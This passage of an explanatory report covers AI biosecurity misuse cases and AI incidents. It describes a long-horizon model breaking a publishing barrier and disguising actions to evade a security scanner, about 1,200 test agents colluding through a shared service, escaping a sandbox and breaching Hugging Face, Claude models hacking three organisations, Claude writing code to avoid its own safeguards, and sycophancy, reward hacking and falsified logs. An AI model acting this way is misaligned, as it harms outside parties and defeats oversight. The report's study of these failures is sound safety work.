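The two toxin cases are the most ambiguous. In both, the researchers described largely medical aims, such as new painkillers, and had state support. The researcher in the second case asked Claude to keep the identities of the toxins and proteins vague in quarterly progress reports. Anthropic banned the accounts for using Claude from unsupported regions, so it didn't have to prove anything about the research.

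### The 30-day sweep

Besides the five chosen cases, Anthropic examined 30 days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions and found roughly 35 distinct research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, and some had notable potential for misuse. Anthropic did not say how many were in the second group, but it can be no more than about 17, since most of the 35 were in the first.

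The sweep doesn't give a rate for all Claude users, because it covered only institutions that Anthropic already considered a concern. Anthropic also had to recognise them, and the five cases show that some users work hard to avoid recognition. A similar sweep of universities in supported countries would probably also find research that could be misused, since a lot of vaccine and drug research could be. Without that comparison, readers can't tell whether the institutions in the sweep were unusual.

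### How the cases differ from the novice threat model

The old threat model was of an attacker with harmful intent and little skill. Anthropic's cases involve skilled people whose intent is unknown. Many of them seem to have laboratories, colleagues and funding, so the obstacles that held back the novices in the trial would not stop them. Assessors would also need to measure a different kind of uplift, which is how much faster or further a working virologist gets with Claude than with the literature and a good colleague. A trial with novices can't measure this.

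Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) makes a similar distinction between lowering barriers for people without expertise and raising the ceiling of harm, meaning the worst that sophisticated actors could do. The cases show interest from people who could in principle raise that ceiling, but they don't show that Claude raised it, since most of the help they describe is writing, analysis and planning. The venom project comes closest, because it combined Claude with software that generates and improves molecules. RAND, an American research organisation, says that assessments of how AI agents work with such biological tools are limited, so evaluations have not examined this combination well either.

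Anthropic's classifiers mostly let the toxin work through by design. They were meant to keep novices from information about known weapons with potentially catastrophic effects, and the toxin work involved experts studying new compounds. In the orthopoxvirus case, the stated aim of weakening the virus helped the application pass. The classifiers may have worked perfectly by their specification. A test using a novice's questions would give them a high score without revealing that they let through cases like these.

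In 2025, Anthropic could not rule out that Opus 4 would help a novice. In September 2026, it said evaluations had clearly shown that Opus 4 was well below the point where it could meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous research. These statements can both be true because they concern different kinds of user. Anthropic no longer offers the assurance about sophisticated users for its current models, and it has restricted a wide range of biological questions on Claude Fable 5.

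That decision was based on capability, and Anthropic describes it as a precaution taken while the evidence was uncertain. The cases add evidence that skilled users want this help and will make some effort to get it.

### Whether the scientists meant harm

*Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, a New York Times article by Volz, quotes Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, as saying that the company doesn't know whether anyone meant to turn the chikungunya research into a weapon. Andrew Weber, a former Pentagon official responsible for biological defence, went further than the evidence when he told the newspaper that the findings were examples of "state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using leading models.

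Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, told Gounder that one cannot tell from the cases whether the research was connected to a weapons programme. All the pathogens occur naturally and threaten public health, so there are good reasons to study them. The American military also funds research on infectious diseases to protect its troops. To judge a project, Koblentz would look at the researcher's publications, the institution's affiliations and funding, and evidence that the country has an active weapons programme, little of which appears in conversations with a chatbot.

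The users' efforts to hide are weaker evidence than they first appear. A scientist in a country where Anthropic blocks Claude has to get around the block to use it, whether to study vaccines or weapons. Suppose that one in 100 such scientists works for a weapons programme. If both groups are equally likely to disguise their location, learning that someone did so leaves the probability that they work for one at 1%. Hiding the subject of the research could be more informative. If weapons researchers did that five times as often as the others, it would raise the probability to about 5%. But other scientists also keep their subjects vague to protect unpublished results.

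Anthropic answers that competent weapons researchers would look innocent. It cites Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, which employed thousands of scientists, most of whom believed their work was basic or defensive research. This history is a good reason not to treat a stated medical purpose as proof of innocence. But if an innocent explanation never counts in a researcher's favour, conversations can only increase suspicion, and any evidence that could clear someone has to come from elsewhere.

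### Who can check Anthropic's account

In *AI has been misused for biological weapons research, surveillance and cyber attacks*, Combs quotes a critic on X who complained that Anthropic's claims "cannot be verified". That is largely true for the public, who can't look up an unnamed institution's publications or repeat the estimate of uplift without the conversations. Anthropic had a fair reason to withhold the names, since naming them might have exposed innocent scientists to harm.

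Weber and Susan Monarez, a microbiologist and former director of the CDC, reviewed the report before publication. They could judge whether the research it describes sounds worrying, which is different from checking the records behind it. Anthropic shared its findings on the chikungunya case with government authorities and the other affected AI companies, which may be able to confirm some of them. For example, the company whose model received the refused requests could check whether the model answered them.

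Anthropic also wrote the rules, built the classifiers, chose the cases and estimated its own model's contribution. It has a commercial interest in how the cases look, and ABC News' *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of AI* (2026) reports that it was planning to sell shares to the public that autumn. Alarming cases can make a model look powerful, and successful blocks make its safeguards look good. Ho and Berg were more concerned about the opposite incentive, that companies would underreport dangerous abilities to avoid the burden of stronger safeguards.

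Some of the details are embarrassing for Anthropic, which makes them easier to believe. The operator of the chikungunya platform returned within days, Claude helped write code to avoid its own safeguards, and Opus 5 drafted an application for an anonymous customer. The claim that the influenza researcher received only limited help is more convenient for Anthropic, so it deserves more scrutiny.

### Whether trusted access is the only safe option

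Anthropic concludes from the toxin cases that "the only safe way" to provide frontier biological capabilities is through trusted-user programmes, in which the company checks who people are and where they work before giving them access.

The same technical question can come from someone developing a drug or a poison, and a classifier that sees only the question must treat both people alike. Depending on how strict it is, it will either obstruct the drug developer or help the poisoner, so the company needs information from outside the conversation. The cases support this part of the argument, because neither Anthropic's investigators nor the outside experts could determine the purpose of the research, even with far more time than a classifier has.

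But trusted access may still be unsafe. The influenza researcher was affiliated with a credible institution, and the orthopoxvirus application came from a laboratory with high-containment facilities. A programme open to any scientist at a real laboratory might have admitted both. To exclude them, it would also have to decide which countries and institutions to trust. That may be sensible, and Weber argues for denying these models to researchers in Russia, China and North Korea. Even then, the programme would be judging institutions because it can't judge intent, so it could still admit an untrustworthy person who works at a trusted institution.

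Trusted access would not have stopped everything in the five cases either. It would have hindered anonymous customers of resellers, who would have needed a verified identity to get the strongest help with biology. But resellers might borrow or steal a verified account, as the suspected ShinyHunters affiliates did with stolen keys. Editing a document and writing software to route requests are also general skills that a company can't easily reserve for approved biologists. The chikungunya researchers could still have used another company's model.

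Restrictions at one company therefore do more good if others have them too. OpenAI announced GPT-Rosalind, a model for the life sciences, in April 2026 and limited access to approved customers. In May, OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* announced wider access for vetted developers and American government partners working on defence against disease. Google DeepMind also plans to provide trusted access to its models, according to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*. None of these programmes applies to models that people can download and modify.

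Anthropic's final recommendation is more moderate than its claim about the only safe way. It proposes filters for the most dangerous content, trusted access for capabilities that need it, and enough data retention to detect misuse. The Frontier Model Forum also treats trusted access as one of several measures, along with logging, human review and checks by companies that make DNA to order. The DNA companies' checks have an advantage in cases like these because they apply whichever model a person has used.

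How much a company's restrictions hinder legitimate researchers depends on how much biology they cover. According to a TIME article that Vesti.bg's *Твърде опасен за хората?* relays in Bulgarian, James Diggans of the DNA company Twist Bioscience finds models' refusals frustrating but thinks they are the right decision. Trusted access could reduce that frustration for scientists at well-known institutions, but small laboratories and researchers in poor countries may find it harder to qualify, even if their work is just as valuable.

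Another question is who should decide whom to trust. Tom Inglesby, director of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, credited Anthropic with finding and publishing the cases but objected that its efforts were voluntary. No American policy requires companies to evaluate their models for biological risks that could threaten national security. In the TIME article, Connor Leahy of ControlAI, a group that campaigns for AI regulation, compares this to letting companies decide how much pollution they may put in drinking water. A government could set common rules for admission and hear appeals from researchers a company turns away. It may also have intelligence about weapons programmes that would help establish users' intent, which Anthropic could not determine from their conversations.

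## Incidents in products and inside companies

In each incident below, a company unknowingly made its product worse, or a model with a legitimate task did something that nobody had authorised. Nobody set out to misuse a model. Some of the incidents happened in public products and others in internal tests.

### A ChatGPT update that flattered its users

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT that was sycophantic, meaning that it tried too hard to please. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the model flattered users but also confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, which could be dangerous for someone in poor mental health. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to the company's first statement on the problem, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

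The update had been through the usual review. It generally did well on automated tests of its abilities and behaviour. The safety tests that could block a release mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, which gives a small group of users the new version and compares their reactions with everyone else's, and the group seemed to like it. The only warning came from expert testers, who spend a lot of time talking to each new model before release. Some said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but none named sycophancy.

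OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process, although some of its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance. It therefore had to weigh favorable measurements against a vague unease, and it now says it was wrong to go with the measurements.

A larger A/B test would probably not have helped, because people may approve of an answer precisely for flattering them. The disempowerment study of Claude conversations later found a similar pattern in users' ratings. OpenAI had also begun to use thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward signal, a score that the model learns to raise during training. User approval therefore influenced both the training and the test that should have caught its side effects. OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes that had each looked beneficial alone had together weakened the main reward signal that kept sycophancy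 in check.

OpenAI watched early use and user feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version of the model on Monday. A few days of public use were enough to reveal the fault because it was common.

The company also said it had learned how many people now asked ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had seen less of a year earlier. This change in use could make an older evaluation inadequate, as could the growing freedom that users give to agents. OpenAI added sycophancy tests to its release process and promised to block releases over behaviour problems, even when it cannot measure them precisely.

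### A persistent model inside OpenAI

The next incidents involved an OpenAI model designed to work alone for very long periods. It had disproved a conjecture of the mathematician Paul Erdős, and a limited group inside the company was using it under monitoring. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) says that this use revealed failures that the company's existing evaluations had missed.

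In one internal test, the model worked on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told it to post its results only on Slack, a workplace messaging service. The contest's instructions were to publish on GitHub, a public site for sharing code, and the model followed those instead. A barrier should have kept it from publishing there, and earlier models had given up at that point, but this model spent an hour finding a weakness in the barrier.

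OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other participants had already seen it, and six later record-setting entries cited it. The consequences were mild because the model had shared a useful training method. If it had published a customer's data, closing the page would not have undone the disclosure.

In another case, the model noticed that other systems had submitted successful but private solutions to its problem and tried to obtain them. When a security scanner blocked the attempt, the model disguised its actions to get past the scanner. It described this openly to the user and in its reasoning.

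Safeguards that judge one action at a time can miss such behaviour, because each step may look acceptable even if nobody would approve the outcome. Short tests can miss it too. If a model took an unauthorised step once in every 10,000 actions on average, a 20-action test would reveal the problem 0.2% of the time, while a 5,000-action task would produce at least one such step 39% of the time. OpenAI found that its models became worse at remembering instructions during long tasks, so the rate may also rise as a task goes on.

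OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new evaluations, trained the model to remember instructions for longer, and added a monitor that follows the whole task and can interrupt it. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions. OpenAI rated the actions they missed as low severity. In one of these, the model explored other machines on the network without good reason and tried but failed to access some that belonged to other employees. If the severity rating reflects only the damage done, it understates what a failed attempt reveals about the model.

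OpenAI published this account on 20 July 2026 and said it had seen no serious circumvention of safeguards since restoring access several weeks earlier. The same day, its investigators found evidence that other OpenAI agents had broken into another company. This doesn't contradict OpenAI's statement, which concerned internal use, because the break-in came from tests. But OpenAI's monitoring of models' reasoning had concentrated on its staff's coding work, so the tests had less of the monitoring that internal use had shown to be necessary.

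### The attack on Hugging Face

The other company was Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. On 16 July it disclosed an attack by an autonomous AI agent. It had reported the attack to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible. Five days later, OpenAI said its models were behind the attack, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

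The models had been taking ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that test whether a model can turn a flaw in a program into a working attack. OpenAI says in its technical report on the incident that it had switched off the classifiers that block such work for customers, because it wanted to measure the models' full abilities. Safety therefore depended on a sandbox, an isolated computer environment. The models had no direct internet connection but could get software through a shared internal service.

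Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents, and did not intend to release. A smaller part came from GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available but had reduced safeguards here.

The agents found previously unknown flaws in the shared service and reached the internet. They then used credentials that Hugging Face users had accidentally exposed, along with flaws in the company's systems, to gain deeper access. They downloaded four private code repositories and obtained some internal data and production credentials. They went from their first foothold to administrative access across several groups of machines in less than 13 hours.

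Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several warnings and failed to act on them. The company's own chronology supports this.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | How people responded |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Left messages for one another and reached the internet during training | An internal OpenAI team noticed both |
| 27 June | Scanned OpenAI's research network | Responders traced the alert to ExploitGym but advised that the run need not stop |
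| 4–6 July | Overloaded the shared service, over which they had gained administrator control | OpenAI rebuilt the service and resumed cyber evaluations on 7 July |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face cut off their access |
| 19–20 July | Took control of parts of OpenAI's own research systems | An alert led OpenAI to stop the test and connect it to the attack |

Agents in a hacking test are supposed to probe computers, so an alert about probing may seem like a sign that the test is working. This helps explain the decision on 27 June. Harmless activity that looks like an attack, known as a "hard negative", makes detectors unreliable, but this time the alarm was real. OpenAI's responders had to decide whether the agents were attacking the right computers, and they could not tell from the alert alone.

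OpenAI's failure to get relevant evidence from its own models to the people who needed it is harder to excuse. One team had seen the agents exchanging messages in May, but in early July the leaders responsible for incident response still did not understand how important those messages were.

OpenAI says its current monitor of models' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. This is plausible, since the agents often wrote openly about cheating. But the company made the estimate after it knew what had happened, and the outside investigators were not asked to check it.

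### How separate agents became a group

Two staff members of the evaluation non-profit METR and a researcher from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI examining the records. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which should have been isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face.

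Impossible tasks played a large part. Each task told the agent to use one particular flaw, but often that flaw did not permit a successful attack. Agents that could not succeed honestly looked for ways to cheat, and this often led them to the shared service, where they found messages from others in the same position. OpenAI reports that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, or 22%. These made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on their message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as one that some model had solved.

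The impossible tasks also cast doubt on the test scores. According to METR, ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30–40% of the tasks are impossible to solve in the intended way. If so, models can have solved at most 70% that way, yet at least one model had given a correct answer to 78%. Either the estimate is too high or models got some of those answers another way, in which case the test overstated the skill it was meant to measure.

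OpenAI and METR differ on why the agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI says the agents were looking for solutions to their tasks. METR found that within hours they had worked out how to generate the right answers, but had concluded from a paper about ExploitGym that the grader would also check how they got those answers. METR thinks they attacked mainly to learn how the grading worked. OpenAI had not included that check, so the agents could have cheated successfully without leaving the sandbox.

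Better protection of the answers would remove the motive that OpenAI describes, but not the one that METR describes. METR's account is better supported on this point because it draws on about 1,300 transcripts that include the agents' reasoning.

Communication made the agents much more dangerous. Suppose 10,000 isolated agents each have a one-in-10,000 chance of finding a way out. The chance that at least one succeeds is 63%, but on average only one gets out. If that agent can post instructions, all the others can get out too. Something similar happened at Hugging Face. One agent discovered how to extract data from the company's servers, another repeated the method and shared it, and hundreds then switched from other projects to the attack. A test that runs one agent at a time can't measure this danger.

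Some agents also gave up their own chance of success to help the others, for example by running experiments that were almost certain to ruin their tasks. Of the 533 agents that METR counted as already active on the board, more than 90% quickly joined the attack. In their reasoning, they acknowledged that the attack was outside their task and unethical, but said it would help the group. An assessor who assumed that each agent would pursue only its own score would not have predicted this.

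The transcripts are imperfect evidence. In about 7% of them, METR found that agents had falsified the recorded results of some of their actions. These were small, obvious tests of a method the agents meant to use against the automatic grader, but METR could not rule out subtler cases. There was also so much text that METR needed AI assistants to read it, and it used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. METR saw no sign that these assistants had lied, though they made mistakes and tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reading about.

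### Three breaches at Anthropic

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reported that Claude models had reached the internet in connection with a test environment run by another company, and had then gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems.

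The models were Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal research model. Each was working on a "capture the flag" exercise, in which the player breaks into a practice system to retrieve hidden data. Mexico Business News' *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies* says all three wrongly assumed they were still inside a simulation.

Anthropic began its review on 23 July, suspended all cyber evaluations the same day and had identified the three incidents by the next. The earliest dated from April, so Anthropic had missed it for about three months. State of AI's *Anthropic Says Claude Models Breached Three Organizations During Cybersecurity Tests* (2026) adds that two of the three organisations had not noticed the intrusions. Other developers' clean records from that period are therefore reassuring only if someone has searched the transcripts.

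Anthropic found three breaches in a review of more than 141,000 test runs, according to PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (2026). That is about one breach in 47,000 runs, but this rate may understate how often Claude would attack a real system it could reach, because most of the runs may have had no internet connection. If only 300 had one, for example, the rate among those would be one in 100. Estimating the model's tendency requires knowing how many runs gave it the opportunity.

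### When the test is the hazard

The incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic show that tests meant to reveal danger can themselves cause harm. To find out the most a model can do, a developer may remove its safeguards, ask it to attack something and give it much more time than a customer would. OpenAI found that agents allowed to reason more were more likely to join the message board, and some were allowed far more reasoning than its products offer.

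When a cyber evaluation removes a model's safeguards, containment has to replace them. The evaluation therefore needs its own threat model, covering what the agents could reach, whether they could communicate, who would notice and how quickly someone could stop them. An assessment tied to a planned release would not have covered the main model in the Hugging Face attack.

OpenAI now wants several independent barriers around such tests. Two barriers that each fail in 1% of attempts will both fail in only one attempt in 10,000 if their failures are independent. If both depend on the same software, a single flaw could defeat them together and raise the chance of failure to nearly 1%. The shared service at OpenAI created this kind of weakness because the agents used it both to communicate and to reach the internet.

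### Configuration errors or model tendencies

Anthropic attributed its models' breaches to a "configuration error", according to bne IntelliNews' *Anthropic says Claude AI models breached three companies during cyber tests* (2026). The machine-written summary in the OECD's incident database entry, *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), also attributes them to misconfigured test environments. Fortune (2026), however, wrote that the models "broke out" of an environment that should have been isolated. A configuration error suggests that the main remedy is better test setups, while Fortune's account suggests that the models themselves have to change.

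The evidence suggests that configuration was the main cause of Anthropic's cases. Someone had left an internet connection open, and the models were following an instruction to hack what they took to be a practice target. A model that behaves this way might never attack a system it knows to be real. But the mistake still reflects on the models, because a careful human tester who came across an unfamiliar company's computers would stop and ask whether they were part of the exercise. Recognising the limits of an assignment matters more as models take on longer tasks in less controlled settings.

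Configuration explains much less of the Hugging Face attack. The setup had flaws, but the agents had to search for them and continue past barriers that OpenAI had put there deliberately. The earlier persistent model also got past a barrier where its predecessors gave up, so the difference in that case was the model.

The behaviour also appeared in tasks that had nothing to do with hacking, where OpenAI had not asked for an attack. On 8 May, an agent that was supposed to complete a spreadsheet could not open the files it needed, so it tried to break into the shared service. Another agent had to make a social media post show a particular time, which the website did not allow, so it took control of the computer and changed the time that way. Training then rewarded it for finishing the task.

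OpenAI reviewed past training runs and found that cheating had become more common over the runs that contributed to the attack. In one run, agents also probed their surroundings more often as training went on. The overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents stayed about the same, but the more serious kind rose sharply. This is good evidence that training strengthened the tendency, although it comes from the company's own analysis. METR's investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose, but The Decoder reports that METR wants independent researchers to examine this after an incident, including whether the planned remedies would address the cause.

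OpenAI calls the attack an "outlier scenario" that required impossible tasks, very persistent models and messages between agents to coincide. The full combination may be rare, but the individual conditions were not. Agents had been leaving one another messages since May, and OpenAI admits that it cannot ensure every training task is solvable. Customers will also set impossible tasks, usually without knowing it.

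The best argument for the configuration reading comes from OpenAI's preliminary experiments with its normal safeguards. The instructions and software that customers use cut the model's tendency to compromise outside systems by a factor of more than 100 in some cases, so one should not apply the rate from an unprotected test to the public product. But even a hundredfold reduction could leave about seven attackers out of 700, and a single agent had been enough to find a way in. The true number might be lower, since a few agents might never find one another, but OpenAI's experiments don't establish that.

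Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, nevertheless called the attack "a major warning shot" in a personal post for Planned Obsolescence. A reader replied that the agents may just have been trying very hard to complete their tasks, and that communication and concealment helped them do so. That explanation is simpler but hardly reassuring. Hugging Face suffered the same breach whatever the motive, and a model that breaks into other people's systems whenever that helps with a task has a dangerous tendency even if it means no harm.

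### Assigning causes across the system

The two readings conflict only if each incident must have a single cause. Safety engineers who analyse accidents in complex systems usually ask which controls should have prevented the harm and why each one failed. Asking the same questions about these incidents reveals causes at every level.

| Incident | Model | Tools and surroundings | Permissions | Organisation |
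|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update | Training favoured agreeable answers | ChatGPT's memory of users sometimes made the problem worse | Not a cause | No sycophancy test; good measurements outweighed testers' doubts |
| Long-horizon model | Kept trying after barriers stopped it | Flawed sandbox; safeguards that judged single actions | Conflicting instructions about where to publish | Evaluations designed for shorter tasks |
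| Hugging Face attack | Had learned to cheat and to probe its surroundings | Impossible tasks; a shared service that let agents communicate | Shared credentials gave agents more access than they needed | Test continued after an alert; teams did not share what they knew |
| Anthropic's breaches | Took real systems for simulated ones | Internet connection open by mistake | Access to systems outside the exercise | Nobody found the earliest breach for about three months |

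Permissions are easy to overlook because computers often enforce them badly. In June 2026, an AI agent opened non-public files on a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Being able to open a file is not the same as having permission to read it. People usually recognise the difference from context, but an agent that treats every file it can open as permitted will not. It makes sense for the system's owner to lock the files and for the developer to train the agent to respect permissions, since either measure may fail.

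Looking for causes at several levels also prevents a company from choosing the most convenient one. A developer might prefer to blame a contractor's network settings because it can fix those in a day, while retraining a model takes much longer. Anthropic partly avoided this temptation when it said it was approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone", even though another company ran the test environment, according to Mexico Business News.

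OpenAI has announced changes at all four levels, including stricter isolation, less access for test agents, and training that discourages cheating. The organisational change may be the quickest to make a difference. When OpenAI's monitor raises one of the most serious alerts, staff have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm, and if they can't, they should pause the activity. Under the old practice, responders on 27 June could let the test continue even after tracing suspicious activity to it. The new rule will sometimes interrupt legitimate research, especially in hacking tests. But a pause only delays the company's work, while a missed attack may harm people who never agreed to take part in the test.

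## Replaying real conversations to test a new model

OpenAI found out how sycophantic its GPT-4o update was only after releasing it, because its release process had no test for sycophancy. In June 2026, the company published a method called Deployment Simulation that might catch such faults before release, even if nobody has thought to test for them. It has an unreleased model respond to real conversations from earlier deployments and counts how often the replies go wrong. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives an overview, and Williams and colleagues give the full results.

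A simulation predicts how often a fault will occur in ordinary use, so OpenAI can check the prediction a few weeks after release. Most safety tests instead measure how a model handles difficult cases.

### The five steps

Suppose OpenAI wants to replace GPT-5.2 with GPT-5.4 in ChatGPT. The simulation works as follows:

1. The researchers choose user messages at random from recent conversations with GPT-5.2. They keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest.
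2. GPT-5.4 writes the next reply, using software as close as possible to that of the public product.
3. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that OpenAI doesn't already track.
4. The researchers add any important discoveries to their list and freeze the instructions for the AI grader that counts each behaviour. The rates it finds in the simulated replies are the forecasts.
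5. If OpenAI releases the model, the same grader counts the same behaviours in real conversations with GPT-5.4.

The last step shows whether the audit missed an important new fault, whether each known behaviour became more or less common as predicted, and how close the predicted rates were.

GPT-5.4 writes only one reply in each conversation. If a user asked three questions about a tax return and the researchers chose to replay the third, GPT-5.4 has to continue from GPT-5.2's first two answers. The user might have asked a different third question if those answers had been different. In preliminary experiments, Williams and colleagues found that simulating several turns did not meaningfully improve their estimates. But a harm that builds up slowly, such as a user's growing attachment to the model, may require longer simulations.

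### Testing the method on ChatGPT

The study used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. About 700,000 were with GPT-5.4, and about 200,000 were with each of GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. The researchers tracked 20 behaviours. Eleven concern harmful content, such as hate speech or encouraging emotional dependence. The other nine include inventing search results and falsely claiming to have finished a task. GPT-5 graded the replies. When grading for the nine behaviours, it also read the tested model's chain of thought, which is the reasoning a model writes before answering.

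The sample left out business customers, conversations with attached files, the API, and OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. It therefore contains little use like that in the cyber cases, where attackers often worked through coding agents.

Williams and colleagues compared their forecasts with two alternatives. The first was to use "Challenging Prompts", real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. OpenAI reports models' results on these prompts in its system cards, which are its safety reports on new models. The prompts cover only nine of the 20 behaviours. The second was to assume that each behaviour would stay as common as it was with the previous model.

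The forecasts for the older models were retrospective, but those for GPT-5.4 were a stricter test. The team registered a first set on 6 March 2026, before the release. After the release, the team made the simulation more realistic and registered a new set on 20 April, a day before any member looked at the real rates. The April forecasts were therefore made without knowledge of the real rates, but they came too late to inform the release.

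### What the forecasts got right

For behaviours whose real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction of the change in 12 of 13 cases (92%), compared with seven (54%) for the Challenging Prompts. This is a small sample, drawn from three releases. It makes sense to concentrate on large changes, but nobody knows before a release which behaviours will change that much. Across all 27 cases that both methods covered, the simulation was right 20 times and the prompts 16 times.

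Three of the prompts' six wrong predictions were about extremism. None of the models had failed any of the extremism prompts, so the test predicted no change, which the researchers counted as wrong each time. Without extremism, the simulation was right nine times out of ten and the prompts seven. OpenAI could make the extremism test more informative by finding harder prompts, so the advantage of replaying conversations may be smaller than the gap between 92% and 54% suggests.

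The simulation did no better overall than assuming that nothing would change. Its forecasts were closer for 11 of the 20 behaviours in GPT-5.4, but its average score was slightly worse. The table shows some of its best and worst forecasts, in cases per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2's real rate | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4's real rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
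| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Presenting invented facts as true | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation's forecast for lying about tools is impressive. OpenAI could have used it to anticipate that the behaviour would triple, which it could not have done from the previous rate. But the simulation also predicted that emotional reliance would fall slightly, when it more than doubled, a troubling error after the sycophancy episode.

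The researchers' scoring method gives more weight to common behaviours, so a few of them largely decided the result. The success with lying about tools almost exactly offset the failure with invented facts, and calculator hacking accounts for most of the remaining deficit. A prediction of no change is also hard to beat when rates change little. For nine of the 20 behaviours, the rate changed by less than a factor of 1.5 between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, which is smaller than the simulation's median error as reported by OpenAI.

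Williams and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.91 between predicted and real rates, measured on a logarithmic scale. This shows that the method can tell common behaviours from rare ones. It is little evidence that the predicted rates are accurate, because forecasts that were all three times too low could still correlate perfectly with the real rates.

The March forecasts, the only ones OpenAI had at the time of release, did not significantly beat either alternative. The April forecasts clearly beat the Challenging Prompts (p = 0.006, meaning an advantage this large would be very unlikely by chance). The team then found errors in the figures it had compared the forecasts with, and correcting them weakened the result to p = 0.047. Williams and colleagues say this result should not count as confirmatory because the team made the corrections after seeing the real rates.

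The rates also often varied more from week to week with the same model than between one model and the next, though OpenAI's changes to ChatGPT's instructions during those weeks may explain part of this. Williams and colleagues drew on conversations from a long period and now think the most recent ones might have given better forecasts. OpenAI similarly warns in the GPT-5.5 system card that both the traffic and the company's processing of it drift over time.

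### Calculator hacking

In ChatGPT, GPT-5.1 developed a habit of using its web browser tool as a calculator while behaving as though it had run a search. Even when the answer was correct, this gave the user a false impression of where it came from. Williams and colleagues class this as reward hacking, in which a model learns to earn a good score in training without doing what the score was meant to encourage. It was the only significant new kind of misaligned behaviour they knew of in ChatGPT traffic during the period they studied.

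When researchers replayed GPT-5 conversations with GPT-5.1, the automated audit found calculator hacking, and it would have found it before release if OpenAI had run it then. This is a good sign, because GPT-5 had not shown the behavior and ordinary user questions were enough to elicit it from GPT-5.1, without prompts written to provoke it. But this is only one success, with a fairly common fault that the researchers already knew about.

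The forecast for GPT-5.4 was much less accurate. GPT-5.2 had done this 11.0 times per 100,000 replies, and the simulation predicted 1.7 for GPT-5.4. The real rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. A developer who relied on the simulation would have expected the problem to nearly disappear, but the rate more than tripled.

To find the cause, the researchers also replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. If r(5.4→5.2) is the rate when GPT-5.4 continues GPT-5.2's conversations, and r(5.4) is its real rate after release, the error splits into two parts:

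forecast / real rate = [r(5.4→5.2) / r(5.4→5.4)] × [r(5.4→5.4) / r(5.4)]

The left-hand bracket measures the effect of using an older model's conversations. The right-hand bracket measures how much the simulated environment differs from the real product, because it compares the same model on the same kind of conversations.

Most of the error for calculator hacking came from the environment. Williams and colleagues suspect this was mainly because they generated the replies with different software from ChatGPT's. With a perfect environment, their largest error for any behaviour would have been a factor of about 2.5. They say they have since fixed the software, but only new forecasts can show how much that helped. The two parts of the error can also cancel out, so an accurate forecast may be partly luck.

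Errors of this size also make the accurate forecasts harder to use. Before GPT-5.4's release, nobody could have known that the simulation was right to predict a rise in lying about tools but wrong to predict a fall in calculator hacking. A developer can partly guard against this by first replaying the old model's conversations with the old model itself, since the real rates of these behaviors are already known. If the simulation gets those rates wrong, its forecasts for the new model deserve less trust.

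### Whether models can recognise the simulation

According to OpenAI, evaluation awareness has already influenced the results of some alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. Replayed conversations should contain fewer clues that the model is being tested, because real users wrote the messages.

Williams and colleagues measured evaluation awareness in GPT-5.2 in three ways. They asked a separate copy of the model whether each conversation was real or a test. They also searched the chain of thought for statements that the model was being tested for alignment, and for "metagaming", any reasoning about how someone will grade or monitor the model.

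| Measure | Real conversations | Simulated conversations | Traditional tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classified as a test when asked | 5.38% | 5.12% | 98.9–100% |
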